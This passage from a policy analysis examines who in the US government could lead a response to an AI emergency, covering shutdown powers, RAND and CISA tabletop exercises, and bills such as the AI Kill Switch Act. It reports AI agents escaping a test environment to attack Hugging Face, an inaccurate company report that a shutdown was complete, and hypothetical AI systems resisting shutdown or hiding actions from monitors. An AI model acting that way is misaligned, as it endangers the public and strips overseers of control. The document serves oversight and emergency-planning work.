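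| Defense Production Act | President, usually through Commerce | Little | Useful for getting supplies and experts | Same, and a doubtful basis for a shutdown | Yes, to put federal orders first |
| Export controls | Commerce Secretary | Some, by blocking chips and further exports | Useful if foreigners are misusing a hosted model | Partial | Yes, over foreign access |
| Warrant or seizure | Judge | Strong for servers in the US | Strong if there is a crime | Weak if nobody meant it | Yes |
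| Injunction | Judge | Some | Possible | Possible, but untested | Yes |

These emergency powers are weakest for loss of control of an AI system, because most of them depend on a foreign enemy, a criminal or physical damage. A company's own software doing something nobody wanted may involve none of these.

### Can an official order a shutdown today?

The best argument that an official could order an AI model shut off in an emergency is what happened in June, when the commerce secretary sent a letter and two of the world's most powerful models were off that night. If the Commerce Department can do that over a disputed flaw in the safeguards, it could surely do it during a catastrophe, when judges are least likely to interfere. The president could add a Defense Production Act directive, and the Justice Department could ask for an injunction. Some state officials may have more power than federal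 ones. California, where several leading developers are based, lets its governor declare an emergency over causes including "cyberterrorism" and commandeer private property. Governors used similar powers to close thousands of businesses in 2020.

The argument against a federal power to shut down AI models is that Lutnick never ordered Anthropic to switch its models off. He ordered it to keep foreigners from using them, and the company switched them off because that was the only quick way to comply. Under the same letter, a developer that could check its users' citizenship might have gone on serving Americans. The other powers were written for shortages, wars and crimes. After the tariff ruling, a court would want clear authorization from Congress before letting the executive branch shut down a major product, and Congress is still debating bills that would provide it, such as the AI Kill Switch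 Act.

The second argument is legally stronger. For a hosted model with mostly American users, no federal official clearly has the power to order a complete shutdown, though a judge might order one in a grave enough case. The first argument is probably a better prediction of what would happen, since few companies would defy the White House while hospitals were failing, and the courts would take days or weeks to decide who was right.

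A shutdown order would be hardest to enforce against a company that believed its model was safe and had the money to fight the order in court. Its lawyers could ask a judge the same evening to suspend the order, and the government would have to tell the court which law it was using and support its case with evidence it might prefer to keep secret.

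## What tabletop exercises have found

Apart from the incidents of 2026, the main evidence of how officials would behave in the hours before they understood what had happened comes from tabletop exercises. In these, people play officials and decide what to do as an invented crisis unfolds. In exercises about AI, players have repeatedly struggled to work out who caused the crisis, depended on AI companies for information and wished they had a plan. The published results contain very little about which agency should lead, mostly because the organizers had already decided who would chair the discussion.

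### CISA's exercises with companies

On 13 June 2024, CISA held what it described as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. CISA said more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, where they worked through a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system and practiced sharing information about it. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, opened the session and a senior official from the FBI's cyber division closed it, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*.

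Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, hosted a second exercise that September, about an incident in the financial industry. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to learn what companies and agencies would need to tell each other beyond the usual details of a cyberattack.

The June exercise covered threats to the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an AI system or of other systems that depend on it, according to *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook* (Friedman, 2024). A hacker tampering with a bank's chatbot clearly fits that description, but an AI agent breaking into somebody else's company fits less well, because the AI system is the intruder.

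In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, CISA published a playbook that drew on both exercises. It explains what companies can voluntarily tell CISA about an AI-related cyber incident and what CISA does with the information. The playbook does not choose a lead agency, as the 2016 cyber directive had already divided that work between three agencies.

CISA promised to update the playbook regularly. It doesn't appear to have published a new edition, although the White House asked in July 2025 for CISA's playbooks to cover AI systems. It also doesn't seem to have published what the players decided or where they got stuck, so outsiders can't tell whether the FBI and CISA players disagreed.

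### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has run far more exercises than anyone else. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can, and the crises that might come on the way to it. By October 2025 RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. It has now run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

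A typical session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. They usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis unfolds in two turns, with an expert briefing before each, and the players recommend what the president should do.

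In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario, AI agents turn out to be attacking the world's computer systems on their own. RAND ran it four times over about two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 players: seven current or former senior government decision-makers, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts, nearly half of them junior. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of officials.

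The players first learn of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the government confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone.

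What the players wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also deter or forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

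They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, so a wrong guess could have serious consequences. For example, a president who sent the navy toward Taiwan in the first week would have needed Beijing's help the next week.

When players couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, they also favored stronger preventive measures, even ones that would disrupt ordinary life. Some groups looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

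Players in all four groups wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do this. The government would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them foreign. The players also had no list of what to disconnect first, so they started from Homeland Security's general list of critical industries. To study the agents, they would have needed records from the owners of the affected networks and probably experts from AI companies.

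Two groups also discussed the public. Some players thought ordinary people might have to destroy potentially dangerous machines, while others worried that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. They agreed only that the government would need a clear message.

The players wanted a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. Smith and colleagues don't report any discussion of which agency would carry it out.

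Players came closer to the question of leadership in a scenario about unrest at home, in which China runs a propaganda campaign that exploits anger over AI and lost jobs, then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran seven of these games between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials, academics, law students and its own researchers. The players were slow to decide whether they were seeing a protest, a foreign operation or a cyberattack, and they found that state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* recommends naming clear leads for campaigns that cross jurisdictions. The recommendation covers foreign influence, not an AI system that goes wrong by itself, but the confusion over the type of incident would be similar.

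*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another scenario, in which China starts a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have built it and asks the government for help. Players who thought that the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted to act so aggressively that the government would have had to cut short its normal procedures. This suggests that officials may ignore an emergency plan they think is too slow, including the part that names a lead agency.

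The exercises on biology were larger, with 119 participants in ten sessions. The players faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while governments and other groups raced to get similar weapons. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the players' highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. They disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

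RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* also pools 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026. It covers what players in Europe, Asia and business settings thought they would need, and its summary doesn't single out any agency. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 economic games and shares one scenario with the first report, so some games may be counted in both. Players in the economic games worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight.

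### Exercises by other organizations

The most useful exercises outside the United States took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European arm ran them with the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, a rival published an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over the first company.

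*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials in the exercises had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on the developer's account. American officials have a severity scale for cyber incidents, which might shorten a similar debate, but no such scale for models that are dangerous in other ways.

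In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a full-day exercise with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios, though it calls its findings preliminary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation held on the sidelines of a conference in Washington on 8 April 2025. The simulation was a workshop on AI and national security and was not presented as a test of the government's plans.

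In January 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that campaigned for AI regulation, brought together public safety officials, federal agencies and AI experts for a tabletop exercise on how AI could disrupt emergency services. The center's *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* (2025) opens with false fire alarms, which crews must answer even when they suspect nothing is wrong. *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response*, also from the center, quotes its director's conclusion that the threat was "outpacing our preparedness". The first people to deal with an AI emergency might be 911 operators, who would have no reason to suspect an AI system.

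The Future Society comes closest to testing who would respond. It says it works with federal officials, congressional staff, state agencies and their European counterparts to "stress-test" how existing AI laws handle national security crises. Such a test could show whether a report filed under California's law would reach anyone in Washington who could act on it. But the organization doesn't appear to have published the dates, participants or results of these sessions.

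Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI system disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays an October 2026 report by Axios. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of possible events and that it doesn't regard them as inevitable. Part of the companies' planning is about how to explain such an incident to Congress afterward. That is sensible for companies facing new laws, but a government agency would learn more from knowing whom they planned to call first.

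### The exercises compared

The table covers the exercises with the most public detail.

| Exercise | Date | Players | Invented crisis | Published result on leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, at Microsoft | June 2024 | More than 50 experts from agencies and companies | Cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system | None apparent |
| CISA, at Scale AI | September 2024 | Agencies, companies and foreign partners | AI cyber incident in the financial industry | None apparent |
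| RAND, Robot Insurgency | From spring 2025 | 50 people in four groups, mostly analysts | AI agents attack vehicles, robots and utilities | Players wanted a response plan; no discussion of a lead agency |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | Published October 2025 | Six groups | China races to build AGI and a US company claims to have it | Some players would have cut short normal procedures |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | Published April 2026 | 119 people in ten groups | An AI-generated virus causes a pandemic | None apparent |
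| RAND, Societal Warfare | June 2025 to April 2026 | Seven groups | China exploits anger over AI, then attacks AI infrastructure | RAND wants clear leads when a campaign crosses jurisdictions |
| RAND Europe and partners | Published July 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries | Criminals use a state-backed model for cyberattacks | Officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis |

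### Who took charge in the room

In RAND's American exercises, a facilitator playing the national security adviser called the meeting and led the discussion, so somebody was always in charge. In the European exercises, the players acted as the cabinet. CISA's own partnership with companies ran its exercise in Reston. None of these groups seems to have had to establish who was in charge before starting.

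RAND's games give a fair picture of one stage of a crisis, since a president would probably call in senior advisers after an attack that killed 26 people. But they leave out the hours before that meeting, when somebody would have to collect reports from several agencies, notice that they described the same incident, call the AI developer and write options for the advisers. The players received a briefing and options that their imaginary staff had already prepared, so much of a lead agency's work would be over before the first turn began.

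The guest list also made an argument over leadership less likely. Smith and colleagues say they invited officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence community, and the State, Treasury and Commerce Departments. They don't list the Departments of Homeland Security or Justice, which have the leading roles under Directive 5 and the 2016 cyber directive, although the intelligence community includes small parts of both. Somebody may have played the two departments' secretaries, but an analyst playing a secretary for two hours has little reason to defend that department's powers.

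The players' complaint that the government had done no planning needs the same caution. The 2016 cyber plan would have applied from the first day, and Smith and colleagues don't report whether anyone mentioned it. Officials who had used the plan might have worried less about the first turn, when the crisis still looked like an ordinary cyberattack, but just as much about the second.

### How the exercises compare with 2026

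The 2026 incidents were much milder than RAND's scenario and caused no known deaths, but they supported several of the players' concerns.

The players were right that identifying the culprit would be hard. Tracing the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI took about a week, as attribution does in the RAND scenario. But the two companies worked it out without the government analysis that the players had wanted. Nothing public suggests that American officials considered retaliating against China or anyone else during that week, so the most dangerous part of the scenario remains untested.

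The exercises also correctly showed that depending on the developer would be a problem. European officials faced this problem in their exercises, and OpenAI's mistaken report in July that it had shut everything down is a good example of it.

The evidence for the players' doubts about shutdowns looks more mixed. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic worked within hours, but only because the company hosted its own models and chose to comply. The players were worried about switching off thousands of robots and water pumps with different owners, which would be much harder.

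None of the American scenarios described here involved several AI companies causing separate incidents at about the same time, as happened this year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have accidentally left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). An official handling such a case would have to ask several developers whether they shared a supplier.

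The scenario also made the AI agents harder to understand than the real ones have been. RAND's players wanted psychological insight into an AI system that never communicated. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could read the agents' messages to each other and work out what they were trying to do. Investigators might not be able to do this if the agents were running on a thief's computers, because they wouldn't have the logs.

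### How much weight they can bear

Tabletop exercises are better at finding problems than at measuring how common or serious they are. RAND invited its players, often because they already worked on AI or were interested in it. It asked them which capabilities and playbooks they would like to have, and a thoughtful group can always name some. Its analysts then read the notes and decided which themes mattered. They also changed the scenario slightly between runs and chose to emphasize loss of control because its consequences could be so large. Some of the money came from donors known for worrying about AI catastrophes, though RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

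The exercises also remove most of what makes a real response difficult. Players don't have to find a phone number, persuade a company's lawyers or wait for a judge, and no player's agency loses money or prestige if another one leads. Disputes between agencies are one of the main reasons to name a lead agency, so an exercise without real agencies could easily understate how much the lack of a lead agency matters.

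There is still some reason to take the results seriously. The four Robot Insurgency groups had very different members, but players in all of them argued over attribution and asked for a way to shut down particular machines. European officials working on a different scenario also had trouble because they lacked independent information about the model. RAND designed both sets of exercises, however, so an exercise by an agency with its own method would be stronger confirmation.

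RAND may give future players tools that earlier groups lacked, such as fast attribution of an attack or a ready-made playbook. Comparing those groups with the earlier ones would give better evidence about what helps. RAND could also test whether naming a lead agency helps by telling some groups which agency was in charge and leaving the others to work it out.

Exercises can be useful even when their findings are weak, because participants meet people they may need to call in an emergency. For this reason, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wants the government to hold them regularly with companies and nonprofits. These contacts are probably the best argument for the CISA exercises, provided that the people who met there are still in their jobs.

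Crimson Contagion, a much larger exercise held before the COVID-19 pandemic, shows that exercises can reveal problems without leading officials to fix them. The health department ran it between January and August 2019, simulating a flu pandemic that started in China. Real officials from many federal agencies and 12 states took part, doing their own jobs. A draft report from that October, which *The New York Times* revealed in March 2020, described confusion over which federal agency was in charge. By that March the real pandemic had arrived, the problem had not been fixed, and the White House was moving the lead from the health department to FEMA.

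## Proposals for an AI emergency plan and a named lead

Players in RAND's exercises wanted a plan for AI emergencies, and several research groups have described what one should contain. Parts of such a plan already exist. The groups disagree about who should lead. One favors the Department of Homeland Security, and another favors a small office in the Commerce Department. The main bills in Congress would settle who may order a company to stop a dangerous model, but none appears to name a leader for the rest of the response.

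### What a plan would contain

Wasil and colleagues recommend formal plans for particular scenarios, partly because AI risks were missing from the National Preparedness Report, FEMA's regular account of how ready the country is for disasters. They also want a permanent AI emergency unit to forecast which dangerous abilities models are likely to gain, coordinate with other departments and alert the president's national security advisers in a crisis. The recommendation doesn't place the unit in any department.

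CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends contingency plans so that officials can act faster once a risk turns out to be real. For example, government lawyers could decide beforehand which laws would support an order to an AI company, and draft the order. CNAS also wants AI developers to join the planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where companies would warn each other of threats. The White House proposed the center, to be led by Homeland Security, in its AI Action Plan.

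The table shows the main parts of such a plan and how far the government has got with each.

| Part | Purpose | What exists in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Tell officials when to activate the plan | A severity scale for cyber incidents, but no general one for AI |
| Assigned roles | Settle who leads and who helps | Cyber and biological plans, with no agency responsible for finding and stopping a dangerous model |
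| Contact list | Tell officials and companies whom to call | Offices to notify under the October practices, but apparently no hotline for AI emergencies |
| Drills | Test the plan with the people who would use it | CISA's two exercises in 2024 and RAND's games, but no public test of a full federal response |
| Experts on call | Explain what the model can do | CAISI's testers and a reserve under NSPM-11 |
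| Review afterwards | Find out what went wrong | No federal body appears to have this job |

The contact list would be the easiest part to add. It could include a duty officer at each large developer and cloud company, and someone at each agency who would understand the call. Somebody would have to check it every few months, because officials and company staff change jobs.

Members of the House have started something like the review themselves. More than two dozen have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a "rapid-response body" when AI systems malfunction, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Its members would use their contacts in industry, government and intelligence to work out the causes and advise Congress. But a caucus can't issue subpoenas, so it would depend on companies to share information voluntarily.

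### Experts on call

An agency in charge of an AI emergency would need people who understand the model. Many of them work for AI companies, and ordinary federal hiring takes months. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Law & AI, two research organizations, published a report on emergency hiring in November 2025.

Federal law already allows several shortcuts:

- A special government employee can work for an agency for up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job.
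- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits, but not from ordinary companies.
- An agency with a critical need can appoint somebody for 30 days without the usual competition, and extend the appointment for another 30.

The rescue of HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, shows that outsiders can help quickly. The site barely worked when it opened on 1 October 2013. The White House brought in a small group of engineers, including one on leave from Google, and by the beginning of December most people could use it. But an AI emergency might leave less than two months to respond, and outsiders might need security clearances, which the engineers did not need to read the website's code.

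Waiting for security clearances would seriously delay the response to an AI emergency that involved a foreign government. A full background investigation for top-secret access can take many months. Agencies can grant temporary access in urgent cases, but they would be more willing to do so for someone they had already partly vetted.

Conflicts of interest are harder to fix. The engineers who know a model best usually work for its developer and often own shares in it. A federal criminal law generally bars government employees, including temporary ones, from official work that affects their own or their outside employer's finances, although agencies can grant waivers. An engineer from a rival company might have less reason to hide problems but would have a reason to recommend a long shutdown. The safest arrangement is probably for the developer's staff to answer questions as company employees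 while university researchers and former staff advise the government.

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in the national security agencies, provides for a reserve of outside experts. This is the most useful step so far, because the slow work of vetting them could happen before an emergency. It is unclear how many experts have joined or how quickly they could start. Because the memorandum is for those agencies, the health department might need a separate agreement to use the reserve during an outbreak.

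### Who could lead

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that Homeland Security is "naturally positioned" to lead preparations for AI emergencies. The department has experience with emergencies and already coordinates the agencies responsible for each critical industry, such as the Treasury for banks. CSET expects an AI emergency to spread from one industry to another, which would make those relationships valuable. CSET could have made a stronger argument, because Directive 5 already makes the department's secretary responsible for coordinating the response to most domestic incidents.

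The main weakness is a lack of AI expertise, and CSET accepts that both Homeland Security and its partner agencies need more. CISA has also lost many of its experienced staff. If a model's weights were stolen, the department could do little beyond helping the company secure its network.

CNAS recommends making CAISI the government's lead agency for AI risks, with more money and staff. CAISI tests models, knows the companies and belongs to a civilian department, Commerce, so developers might be more open with it than with the FBI or the NSA. But leading on AI risks is mostly year-round work, and CNAS proposes a separate group under two White House offices to coordinate the national security side, so its proposal doesn't imply that CAISI should lead the response to a crisis. CAISI's director is too junior to settle a dispute between the FBI and CISA.

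Congress could give CAISI a firmer legal basis. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would have formally established it within Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The draft would also have required large developers to report accidents to CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That would make CAISI well placed to receive warnings. CSET suggests that a body such as CAISI could take in sensitive reports and pass them to an agency equipped to act on them, such as Homeland Security. CSET's proposal therefore conflicts less with CNAS's than it appears to.

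The National Cyber Director has some advantages over both. Congress created the post to coordinate agencies, and the director works in the White House, outside the rivalries between departments. However, the office is small and has no operations center, and it focuses on cybersecurity, so it would be an odd choice to lead the response to an engineered outbreak. The post also currently has no permanent holder.

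The Super Intelligence Force can reach the president directly and already deals with the leading companies. It could become a permanent crisis office if the White House extended it beyond February 2027 and Trump gave it the authority. For now, its job is only to recommend policy.

The table compares the candidates on a lead agency's five jobs. The ratings are judgments based on each body's current powers and staff.

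| Candidate | Receive the alarm | Decide what kind of incident it is | Direct other agencies | Use or request legal powers | Speak to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security, with CISA and FEMA | Strong; works around the clock and takes cyber reports | Good on cyber incidents, weak on AI models | Coordinates, but can't command other departments | Some for cyber incidents | Strong; already its job under Directive 5 |
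| CAISI | Knows the companies, but has no apparent night desk | Strongest on models, weak on the rest | Weak | None; could ask the Commerce Secretary | Technical advice only |
| National Cyber Director | Relies on other agencies | Fair on cyber incidents | Can call agencies together; depends on the president's support | None | Fair; can speak for the White House |
| Super Intelligence Force | Designing a reporting system | Could draw on intelligence analysts | Close to the president, but can't give orders | None; some members have their own | Fair; has issued public warnings |

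Homeland Security is the best of the four candidates overall, if CAISI's testers work alongside it from the first day. Its advantage is clearest when an AI system is disrupting hospitals or banks. After a theft, the FBI would be a better choice than any of the four, because the work would mostly be a criminal and intelligence investigation.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give Homeland Security clearer power to stop a model than any agency has had. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026. Its posted text would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down.

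The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the director of CISA, could order a company to use that ability after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to find that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
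- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires harm. The last is very broad, because an agent that tidied up files it was supposed to leave alone could arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. The main protection against overuse is that any order must be proportionate to the incident. The Secretary might slow a model down, disable one ability or suspend a single account, and leave everyone else's service running.

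The list doesn't include theft, so a spy who copied a model's weights would not trigger the power, although a model that obtained its own weights without permission would. An order would be of little use after a theft anyway, since the developer can't switch off the thief's copy.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where feasible and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then have to verify this using an audit, the system's own data, an inspection or other forensic work. This check is one of the best parts of the bill, because in July OpenAI reported that a shutdown was complete when it was not, and nobody in government was responsible for checking.

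Companies would have some protection too:

- They could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile.
- They could ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days.
- The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the action ordered.

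Fines could reach $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill would probably need changes to work in an emergency. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. The bill applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. Read strictly, the earnings requirement could exclude a model released this year, because it earned nothing last year. The Secretary could fix this in the annual update of definitions that the bill requires.

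The bill also probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a structured test, which the bill excludes, and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". Congress could settle the matter by excluding only tests that stay contained.

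Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, he also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and go no further. He is probably right that the developer would usually act first, but the power would matter when a company refused, as the executives do in Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario. Government action can also be fast, as when Commerce's June letter to Anthropic took effect within hours.

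Reason also reports concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The posted text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its role in the attack, so the sponsors wrote at least that version without knowing about that role.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, someone would have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be in a good position to do so, because his fellow Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November.

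### Other bills and the September hearing

On 30 September 2026, the Senate's disaster management subcommittee, whose parent committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security, held a hearing on rogue AI. The hearing doesn't appear to have led to a bill that names a lead agency.

The strongest bills since then would give the power to stop models to Commerce. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them:

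- The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill became law, but most other measures would take 18 months.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
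- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to check models.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a response role. Its sponsors say the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That test would let officials act before anyone was hurt, whereas the Kill Switch Act would require an incident to have already happened.

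Anthropic has given members of Congress a narrower draft bill. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Commerce could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable danger of extreme harm in the near future, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Baker Botts notes that the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

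Anthropic's draft and the Kill Switch Act are incompatible. Under one, Homeland Security would order a shutdown and a court would review it later, while under the other the department would have no power to order one. Judges can rule within hours, so asking first might add little delay if the government had its evidence ready, but on the first day of an emergency it often wouldn't. A reasonable compromise would let an official order a shutdown for a day or two and require a judge's approval to continue it.

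If Congress gave Commerce the power to shut down a model, Homeland Security would still usually coordinate the emergency response. This could work, but Homeland Security would need to know whom to call at Commerce at any hour, and Commerce would need to know how many hospitals depended on the model.

A few members of Congress want to go much further. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause development of the most advanced systems until the government had a review process. Landes also describes a proposal for a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. A new department would have the rank that CAISI lacks, but it would take years to build. The Department of Homeland Security took more than a year to open after the September 11 attacks, and it was still working out its emergency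 role when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Lawmakers have not agreed on which ideas to combine or whether federal rules should replace state ones, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January but will have too few seats to override a veto on their own, and Trump has opposed most limits on the industry. Trump could name a lead agency by executive order at any time, though a successor could revoke it.

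### The case against a single lead

There are several good arguments against putting one agency in charge of every AI emergency. The most practical is that these emergencies will rarely look like AI emergencies. Doctors will see an outbreak, or a hospital will see a computer failure. Outbreaks and computer failures already have leads, who would start work days before anybody knew that a model was involved. Changing leaders partway through would mean a handover like the one from the health department to FEMA in March 2020.

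The label would also be hard to apply. Criminals and spies increasingly use AI tools in ordinary hacking, as CISA warned in November. An agency in charge of all AI incidents might soon have to handle most cyberattacks, or spend its time arguing about which ones counted as AI incidents.

Those objections are right about handling the damage, since the health department should treat patients whatever made them ill. They are weaker on the model itself, because existing plans don't clearly assign anyone to identify it, call its developer, warn other developers and confirm that every copy has stopped. An agency could do those jobs without taking over the hospitals. It could also notice when one system had caused several incidents that looked separate, such as a bank failure that the Treasury was handling and a hospital outage that CISA was handling.

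Defenders of the current system can also argue that divided leadership works. The FBI and the health department each know their role in responding to a biological attack. The FBI, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies have handled major hacking campaigns together under the 2016 cyber directive. A single commander would still rely on these agencies and might know less than they do about what to do next.

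But those arrangements work because someone is responsible for every part. The simplest answer may be to add a part on the AI system to the cyber plan and use the same part in the biological plan. CAISI could supply the expertise, and Homeland Security the staff and the telephone line. The plan would also need a named official to settle disputes quickly, since the White House committee that does this for cyber incidents has no clear chair. Under the biological annex, officials treat a suspicious outbreak as an attack until the FBI finds otherwise. They could similarly treat an unexplained failure that keeps coming back as a possible AI incident until CAISI's testers had ruled it out.

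The most serious objection is that an official who could switch off AI models might use an emergency to punish a critic, help a favored company or influence what a model tells people about the government. A handful of companies run models that hundreds of millions of people use for work, news and advice. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the unexplained June letter make this worry plausible.

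The lack of a lead agency didn't prevent the June order. Commerce acted without having a plan, publishing a reason or involving a judge. Congress could reduce the danger of such orders by giving the coordinating job and the power to order a shutdown to different officials. The Kill Switch Act would instead have Homeland Security both coordinate the response and give the order. Its sponsors could answer that people could die while two departments negotiate. But a lead agency without the shutdown power could still take the first call, bring the right people together and tell the public what was happening, which is most of what it would do in an emergency like those of 2026.
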